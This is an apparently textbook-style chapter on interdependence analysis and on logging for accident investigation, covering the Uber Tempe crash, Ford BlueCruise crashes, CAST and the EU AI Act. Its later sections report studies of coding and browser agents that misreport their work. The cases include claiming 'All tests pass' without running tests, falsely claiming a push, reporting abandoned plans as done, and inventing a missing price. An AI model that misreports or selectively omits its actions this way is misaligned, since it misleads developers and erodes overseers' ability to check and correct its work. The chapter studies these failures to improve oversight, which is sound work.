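Centeio Jorge and colleagues ran into this problem with a team of only two. Their first version had three questions about each of five possible arrangements, or 15 ratings per step, and the four researchers who tried it found it overwhelming. The published version has the same questions about only three cases: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. A rule then uses these nine ratings to work out which of the five arrangements are feasible.

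The rule makes this saving by assuming that if the two parties can do a step together, each can also support the other. In the rain example, this assumption would hide the difference between an operator who checks the Recommender's list and a Recommender that checks the operator's list. These two arrangements need different displays.

Johnson and colleagues suggest choosing a suitable level of detail and using the analysis to direct effort to the places where it is most likely to help. This works if the designer knows roughly where those places are. Splitting "find the conditions" into one row for each kind of weather would be worthwhile if the Recommender misses rain far more often than wind, but not if it misses both equally.

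### Components that learn

Rating a component in advance is hardest when its abilities come from training. Designers don't choose the errors a trained recommender makes, and it might handle rain well except in some combination of terrain and light that no tester tried. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, a paper on weapons that use machine learning, notes that engineers cannot easily check such components by inspecting code and have had to limit the components' autonomy. It proposes a modified interdependence analysis that defines what has to pass between person and machine, then uses those requirements to identify the critical functions.

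This helps because designers can set a requirement at the boundary without listing every possible error. A designer who can't predict which conditions a trained recommender will miss can still require it to show all the conditions it counted. But a neural network that takes the whole map as an image may have no list of conditions to show. The designer would then have to choose a different model, perhaps one that identifies conditions in a separate step, and might lose some accuracy. Interdependence analysis is therefore most useful here if designers do it before they choose the model.

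Designers can also measure how people and an agent work together once the agent has been trained. In *Who Is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues point out that leading methods for training agents to cooperate with people measure success only by whether the pair completes the task. They propose measuring interdependence as well. A pair can score well while one of them does all the work, and a table that lists them as supporting each other would then be wrong. But this measurement comes too late to guide the first design.

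AI agents that plan their own work pose a further difficulty, because the designer may not know the steps in advance. Mirsky and colleagues observe that the result a user asks for is often much more explicit than the division of authority between user and agent. In their example, a personal assistant organising someone's week may move a routine appointment without asking, but should not cancel an important meeting.

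A designer could still make a table for this assistant by listing kinds of action instead of steps. Requiring approval for every action would be a poor approach, since Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden users and that referring a decision to someone is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. A row for cancelling meetings would therefore have to list who can approve a cancellation and what that person needs to see first, such as who else is attending and whether the assistant has already told them.

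## Recording interactions to explain failures

An interdependence table sets out what each party should see and do. After a failure, an investigator has to find out what each party actually saw and did, and which rules governed them, including software limits, company procedures and the law. The software or hardware surrounding the system should record the system's side in an action log as events happen. That log and the records of the screen and the person need a common clock, because a small difference in timing can change the explanation. Suppose an operator accepts a bad plan at about the moment a warning appears on the screen. The operator may have ignored the warning if it appeared a second before the click, but not if it appeared a second after.

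### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, video of the operator and her phone records. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

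| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system registered and decided | Alert | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the pedestrian; the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path | None | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Lidar classification switched between unknown object and vehicle; predicted path was either stationary or along the next lane | None | Looking down |
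| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | None | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | None | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking for one second | None | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Still could not avoid the collision; began a plan to slow gradually | Sound | Looking at the road |
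| 0.02 | 39 | Operator's steering disengaged the system | | Turned the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never identified that she was crossing. It predicted an object's path from both its past positions and the usual behavior of that type of object, such as a vehicle following its lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's history. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

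Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second delay in braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Afterwards, if braking as hard as its limits allowed could prevent the collision, the software would do so. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

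With a record of these rules, an investigator can estimate what different rules would have achieved. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation that assumes the brakes respond instantly, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could increase. With both changes, the estimated impact speed falls to about 22 or 23 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped much less.

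The video shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet as part of her job. But the tablet's log showed no input for the last 19 minutes, the video showed her putting a phone in the console before the trip, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive.

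The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber stopped road testing the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked immediately even if that would only make a collision less severe. Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which Uber had previously switched off during automated driving, stayed on. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified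 a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay. But it based this on tests at 25 mph or less, which are weak evidence about what would happen at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

### What each record settled

Without any one of these records, investigators would have had to guess at an important part of the explanation:

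| Missing record | Question nobody could have answered |
|---|---|
| The software's classifications and predicted paths | Did the sensors miss the pedestrian, or did the software detect her and misjudge her path? |
| The times of alerts | Did the operator ignore a warning, or did none come in time? |
| The video and the tablet log | Was she looking at her phone or doing her job on the tablet? |
| The rules for emergency braking | Did the brakes fail, or did the software hold them back as designed? |

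The operator looked up about 0.8 seconds before the alert, so the alert did not prompt her to do so. This order is clear because the video and the driving data shared a clock. If they had used separate clocks that differed by a second, she might have seemed to respond to the alert.

Even a good video recording can understate what a driver could have seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility much better than on the car's forward-facing video. On the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have stopped in time. At the site, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer knew where to look, however, so an unsuspecting driver at 45 mph might not have noticed the pedestrian from that distance.

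### CAST applied to Tempe

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to explain why a whole system allowed an accident. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which equipment, people and organisations limit one another, and accidents happen when those limits are missing or don't work. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the analysis into five steps.

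The analyst begins by defining the loss and the hazard that led to it, then describes the events without assigning blame and lists the questions they raise. In Tempe, the loss was the pedestrian's death, and the hazard was that a car was heading towards a person and nothing was about to stop it. One question is why the car did not brake for an object it had been tracking for more than five seconds.

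The second step is to diagram who controls whom and what information comes back. For Tempe, the diagram would run from the federal and state governments through Uber's managers and supervisors to the operator, the driving software and the car. The camera facing the operator was one source of this feedback, since supervisors could use it to check whether she was watching the road.

In the third step, the analyst examines each part of this structure, asking what it contributed and why its behaviour made sense at the time. The facts that NTSB collected support the following entries:

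| Part of the system | What it contributed | What helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Delayed emergency braking | They feared false alarms and expected the operator to step in |
| Engineers integrating the two systems | Switched off Volvo's collision avoidance | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands |
| Operator | Watched a phone instead of the road | She worked alone and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode |
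| Supervisors | Rarely reviewed the video | They usually checked after someone reported a violation, and nobody had reported her |
| Uber's managers | Replaced crews of two with single operators | A tablet had simplified the second person's job, and the change let Uber run more cars |
| State of Arizona | Did not review Uber's safety plans | It required a written safety statement only for cars with nobody inside |

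The fourth step is to look for problems that involve several parts at once, such as poor communication or changes that gradually weaken a safeguard. In Tempe, the engineers who delayed the brakes and the managers who removed the operator's colleague all relied on one person, the operator, to stay alert through a monotonous job, and the company rarely checked whether she did.

Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators routinely encountered such people on the road. The software still made no allowance for them. An analyst using CAST would ask whether the software engineers had heard about these encounters and, if so, why they had not acted on them.

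The last step is to recommend changes, assign responsibility for them and check whether they work. For Tempe, this would include testing the new driver-monitoring camera to see whether a chime keeps people attentive.

A verdict of "operator error" would point to a much simpler remedy, which is to punish the operator and remind the others of the rules. Uber had already tried this between April 2017 and February 2018, when it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but this did not stop the operator in Tempe from watching a programme.

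There is also good evidence that having Volvo's own system switched on could have saved the pedestrian, even with a distracted operator. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, with no action from the driver. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

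The operator's behaviour is still relevant. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It also identified most of the company's failings without using CAST, so the method's main benefit here is showing how separate decisions depended on the same safeguard. Leveson advises against singling out a root cause, which helps analysts look beyond the last person involved. But CAST doesn't measure how much each factor mattered, so a company that can afford only some of the recommended changes will need other evidence to choose between them.

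### The 2024 Ford crashes

Uber's test car recorded far more than an ordinary car does. In early 2024, two drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. BlueCruise handles steering and speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

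NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's sensor data and camera images stored nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The airbag module showed that automatic emergency braking was available but that the car never requested it. Investigators could not determine whether the radar or camera had detected the stopped car, what the software's confidence level was, or whether it had classified that car as moving or stationary.

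Those answers would lead to different remedies. If the sensors missed the stopped car, Ford needs better sensors. If they detected it but the software was not confident enough to brake, Ford might lower the threshold for braking, at the risk of more false alarms.

A separate module recorded where the driver was looking. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The rest of the time he looked mostly at the central screen, which showed navigation directions. Yet the monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Investigators could recognise the mistake because the module stored the direction of his gaze as well as the software's rating, which alone would have suggested that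 he was watching the road.

In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ford offers a cruise control that adjusts to posted limits, but by design none of the car's recorders stores whether this feature is on or what limit the car has detected. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the recorders whether the car failed to detect the lower limit or detected it and let the driver exceed it.

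The probable causes NTSB gave for these crashes still begin with the driver, as in Tempe. Both drivers were distracted, and the one in Philadelphia was also impaired by alcohol. But the contributing factors now include specific features of the automation. For San Antonio, NTSB cited the car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle, and for Philadelphia, Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise.

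Since Tempe, US regulators have also begun requiring manufacturers to report crashes that involve such systems, but a manufacturer can report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from federal investigators. The NTSB now recommends that regulators require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record when the automation was available, when it was on, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred.

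### Event recorders and the ethical black box

An event recorder stores a short history when something triggers it. The recorders in the Fords' airbag modules respond to a sudden change in acceleration and keep five seconds of data from before a crash, including speed, steering, pedal use and seat-belt status. A federal regulation covers these recorders, but no equivalent rule covers data from driver-assistance systems.

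A five-second recording would have been too short in Tempe, where the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and the radar detected the pedestrian at 5.6 seconds. It would also have missed the operator's repeated glances down throughout the trip, which are the best evidence that her distraction was not a momentary lapse. A designer therefore has to choose a recording period that covers the decisions leading to a failure, which may begin long before the physical event.

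In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that every robot and autonomous system carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously keep a timestamped record of sensor readings, the control software's decisions and the commands the machine carries out. They call it "ethical" because it is meant to help establish who is accountable when a machine causes harm. Such a record would also count towards a system's IEEE 7001 grade for investigators.

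The Tempe car came close to this, but investigators depended on Uber for the driving data. They could partly check it because Volvo's modules had also recorded the car's movements, and those records matched Uber's data, but nobody had a second source for the software's classifications. In San Antonio, investigators needed Ford and one of its suppliers to extract and decrypt the gaze data with a tool that is not on sale. A black box would be more useful if investigators could read it without the manufacturer's help and detect any alteration.

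A recorder would still have limits. Uber's log shows that the software classed the pedestrian as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but not why. With AI agents built on language models, even finding the step that caused a failure can be hard. A recorder inside the machine also doesn't capture everything the person does. In Tempe, a streaming company provided the proof that a programme was playing.

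### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and supervise its operation. The article doesn't list the events to record for most systems, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the log must identify the people who checked each match, among other details.

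Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

These requirements are sensible, but the Tempe crash shows that a company could meet many of them and still have weak oversight. Uber's operator had three weeks of training, clear authority to intervene and a red knob that disengaged the system immediately, but the company did not regularly check that she was watching. This comparison is not meant to show how the Act would apply to Uber, because cars come mostly under separate EU vehicle law.

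The duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and a 2026 incident at Services Australia, the agency that pays Australia's welfare benefits, shows why that matters. The access took place in June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the government learned of it in September. Even if the access happened on the last day of June, a log kept for only 30 days would have expired before OpenAI became aware of it. A six-month log would still have existed when the government found out.

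### Hindsight, surveillance and blame

A detailed timeline can make a failure look more obvious than it was. One member of the Board wrote that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable", and the sequence of wrong classifications looks that way now. But Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone who reviewed those records the day before the crash would probably have worried more about rear-end collisions.

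Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by working out what each person could have known at each moment. The NTSB did this when it calculated how much time an attentive driver would have had to react. The car was leaving a curve when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also calculated the time from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and the pedestrian entered a driver's normal field of view.

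Investigators can also compare the crash with uneventful trips. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. An investigator who studies only crashes can't tell whether looking down like this is rare or routine.

That comparison requires recording people when nothing has gone wrong, which is a form of surveillance. Workers may reasonably object to a camera on their face for a whole shift, especially if managers can use the footage for discipline. Uber described its new monitoring system as a coaching tool, but the system also sends reports to the supervisor. Automated judgements about people can also be wrong. A still image from San Antonio, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. On its own, the image might suggest he was falling asleep,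 but the gaze data show him looking back and forth between the screen and the road.

Designers can limit the intrusion by recording less. Ford's gaze module keeps only five seconds from before a crash and one second from after it, plus the single image. This protects privacy much better than continuous video, but six seconds from the Tempe car would not have revealed the operator's habits. Designers could compromise by storing the direction of gaze for the whole shift without the video, deleting the record after a fixed period if nothing happens, and letting supervisors see only team totals. Ford also collects data remotely only with drivers' consent, which owners can withdraw later without losing BlueCruise, but employees who would lose their jobs by refusing have no comparable choice.

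Fear of blame can also make records less useful, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, but treated phone use while driving as grounds for dismissal. US law offers some protection in accident investigations. The Board does not assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The law generally bars it from publishing cockpit voice recordings. Prosecutors can still bring criminal cases based on other evidence. The Philadelphia driver faces a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was pending with no trial date.

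Many safety specialists favour a "just culture", in which an organisation protects people who report honest mistakes but still acts against recklessness. The Tempe crash shows how difficult it can be to tell the two apart. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as deliberate, but also as a typical effect of complacency in people who monitor reliable automation. A fair policy could hold her responsible for watching a programme while recognising that the job made inattention likely.

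Recording can also direct blame towards the person being filmed. Investigators could measure the operator's glances to a tenth of a second, but Uber could not document how often its managers had checked the videos, because it recorded a check only when it found a violation. A company that continuously records its operators should also keep dated records of its own safety checks and of decisions such as removing the second operator, including who made them and what risks they considered.

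## AI agents that report on their own work

The investigators in Tempe worked from records that the car's hardware and software had produced automatically, but someone who delegates a job to an AI agent usually reads the agent's own account of its work. The best-studied example is the coding agent, a language-model program that reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands and reports back. It might say that it has fixed a login bug and that all tests pass.

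The designer of a display like the Recommender's bar graphs decides what it shows and can check that it is accurate. Nobody designs an agent's messages this way, and the language model that chose the actions also generates the account of them. If the model misreads a test result, its message may repeat the mistake. Lee and See describe how people calibrate their trust partly on information about how a system works, and an agent generates that information itself.

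### Plan, log and self-report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of a coding session. The stated plan is the agent's description of what it will do, written in sentences or as a task list. The action log lists every tool call, meaning each file the agent read or edited and each command it ran. The self-report is the agent's final message to the developer.

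The model writes the plan and the self-report, but the surrounding software logs the actions as they happen, so a researcher can use the log to check the other two. But like the data from the recorders in the Tempe car, the log doesn't include some of what the person does, such as running the tests in another window.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

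### How much a self-report leaves out

Their first measure is omission, the share of logged actions that the self-report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Suppose an agent takes 22 actions to fix a login bug: 12 file reads, 5 edits and 5 commands. Its report mentions one edit and one test run. The report leaves out 20 of the 22 actions, so the omission is 20/22, or 0.91.

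That result is typical of the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, where average omission was 0.906, so reports covered about one action in eleven. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Part of this comes from the counting method. A language model split each report into claims, and each claim could match at most one action. "I updated all twelve settings files" would match only one action, even though it describes twelve. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.93, however informative it is.

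The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared this list with the log using a score called F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) with recall (how much of the log the list covers):

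F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the login session, the model would list one edit and one command. Both are correct, so precision is 1, but recall is only 2/22, which gives an F1 of 0.17. The average F1 over 5,289 sessions was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The true share may be smaller, because a list with no wrong entries scores 0.20 when it covers only a ninth of the actions. But the researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer who reads that the agent edited a file can reasonably assume it read the file first, so a person would probably reconstruct more than the model did.

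### An automated judge that failed its check

Neither measure shows whether the claims in a report are true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to find out by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. They then checked the judge by coding 99 claims by hand, without seeing its verdicts:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
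| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the hand coding agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the hand coding did not. Overall, the judge accepted 66 claims and the hand coding accepted 36.

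The judge labelled 35.3% of all claims as having no support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this number but, because the judge failed the check, draw no conclusion from it about how often agents make unsupported claims. In the hand-coded sample, 63 of 99 claims were unsupported, but this can't be used as the overall rate either, because the researchers picked those claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent what agents write.

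The same judge matched many of the claims to actions, so its errors also affect the omission figure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete than they are. This is mostly right, but the judge also rejected seven claims that were accepted in the hand coding, and such errors make reports look less complete.

Individual cases of misreporting are useful even without a reliable rate. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log shows that it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the last command in the log only checks their status. Developers would want to verify claims like these, but the reports gave them no reason for doubt.

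### Drift toward the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. This is not necessarily a fault, since an agent may learn something from the code that makes its plan obsolete. Developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after sessions that departed further from the plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the self-report then describes the plan or the work. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appear in the plan, in the same order, and subtracted the share that appear in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. All three are in the plan and two-thirds are in the log, so the score is +0.33.

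Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But scores rose as execution departed from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the greatest departures, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Some of this correlation follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the score can't be above zero. The further the agent departs from the plan, the higher the score can go. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records and found almost the same relationship, but this control does not remove the limit on the score. The positive scores in the most divergent sessions are better evidence, since those reports could have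 followed the log instead. Comparing each report with a plan from an unrelated session would help show how much of the resemblance is coincidence.

The six action types are also coarse, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as following its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their results do not show that agents intend to mislead or that their reports are wrong about outcomes.

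### Whether a short summary is a bad one

A report is not defective just because it omits many actions. Most of the actions omitted from the report on the login session are file reads that nobody needs to know about. A report that described all 22 actions would be almost as long as the log, and few developers would read it.

But omission weights all actions equally, so a good summary and a dangerous one can get the same score. Suppose one of the 20 omitted actions was deleting a test that kept failing. The report could still truthfully state that the agent fixed the session check and that all remaining tests pass, and omission would still be 0.91. The developer would almost certainly want to know about the deleted test. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

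Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, come closer to measuring what matters. They had a coding agent work on 37 known bugs in public Python projects and report at four points along the way. A language model then wrote questions about what had happened, such as what had failed and what risks remained. They kept 4,799 questions, and a model answered each one from different records:

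| What the model could read | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the session | 92.7% |

In one session, the agent found that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their password. The reports omitted when this would happen, so a reader could not have known to look into it. When asked directly, the agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but a developer has to know there is something to ask about.

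The gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points on questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, so trivial questions do not explain it. Two people who examined a sample estimated that most of the lost information (55% to 59%) concerned matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail, rather than omitted entirely.

Length is only part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the agent's reports at about the same total length, and the score rose from 67% to between 75% and 76%. They did this for 129 of the 148 points at which the agent had reported, each time rewriting all the reports so far. The model could see the full record, so the result shows that better reports of the same length are possible, but not that agents will write them unaided.

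These results are a much better reason for concern than the omission figure. Their main weakness is that language models wrote the questions, answered them and judged which were relevant, with no developers as readers. A developer who knows the project might fill in some gaps, or might miss things that a model reading every word would notice.

### What developers check

In a study of how people supervise coding agents, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they had developed shortcuts to get through the volume of code:

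- They treated the plan as a faithful account of the work. One developer said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent more on subjects they did not know, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

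The first two shortcuts can fail. In the coding logs, agents abandoned over a quarter of their planned steps and sometimes reported that tests had passed when they had not run them. A developer who asks the agent for test results needs to see the test program's output rather than the agent's description of it.

Not everyone always took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Developers now delegate longer jobs, which are harder to watch or review in full. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later interview study, found similar habits. Several practitioners skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because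 it took too long to read, and one often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

Developers do catch some false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. A language model identified 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The most common complaint, at 38.3%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. An episode could fall into more than one category.

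About 90% of episodes required extra effort from developers or reduced their trust, but did no damage to the system. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the agents are safe, because developers were often the ones who stopped the problem. Only 9% of episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. Of those, 91% required the developer to object, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%.

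Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share about misreporting grew. This growth was not statistically reliable for code editors or command-line tools separately. Misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents, so the spread of those agents may explain some of the growth.

A false claim appears in the data only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation. False claims that developers believed are missing, so the 22.6% does not measure how often self-reports are wrong. The study also can't independently confirm Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results, because over a quarter of its sessions come from the same SWE-chat collection.

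### Linking claims to evidence

An interface could make false claims easier to notice by linking each claim to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action, such as "I edited the login page", to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", to the action that verified it. If no action verified the outcome, they suggest that the interface mark the claim.

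For the login session, the software would look for a test command and its output. It would also have to check that the test ran after the agent's last edit, because an earlier pass does not show that the final code works.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) built a tool that links claims to evidence and tested it with users. This test was the last of three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows users a trace that combines screenshots with its own descriptions of its steps, so the trace is partly an action log and partly a self-report.

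In the first study, 12 people used the existing trace while they ran several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had made up an estimate because it could not find the youth price. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the participant believed the trace's report that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

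In the second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. This is a particular danger with flowcharts, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price.

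The third study tested an improved version of the checklist. Each requirement has a mark to show whether the agent met it, contradicted it or left it unknown. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption takes the user to highlighted text and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this tool and four with the ordinary trace:

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
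|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The linked checklist helped people find errors faster, but a difference of two correct judgements is too small to show that it helped them find more errors. They were also more confident when they were wrong. Similarly, the students in the vehicle task trusted the Recommender more when they had a fuller display, but they didn't reject more of its bad advice. With 12 participants, the checklist study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear in everyday use.

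The design of the checklist may help to explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers made the links and marks by hand, based on the agent's account of its work. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which repeated the claim in a more convincing form. A tick would be more reliable if it appeared only when the log contained independent evidence, such as the output of a test program, although many requirements have no such test. A checklist that links to log entries also can't easily show what the agent failed to do. Participants wanted to know about sources the agent had not consulted, but the log has no entries for those.

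### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Some systems divide a job among several agents, which pass their results to one another. Suppose a planner, a searcher, a writer and a checker produce a price comparison in 12 steps. At step 4 the searcher copies a wrong price, at step 7 the writer uses it in a table, and at step 12 the checker approves the table. Each agent may truthfully report that it finished its part even though the comparison is wrong.

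Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of such failures called MAST. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it, MAST is based on 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and contains 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- System design failures include agents that ignore the task specification or act outside their role.
- Failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and taking an action that does not match the agent's stated reasoning.
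- Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from the last group. A chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that several of the categories, such as losing the conversation history, depend on the agents sharing one process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own private information.

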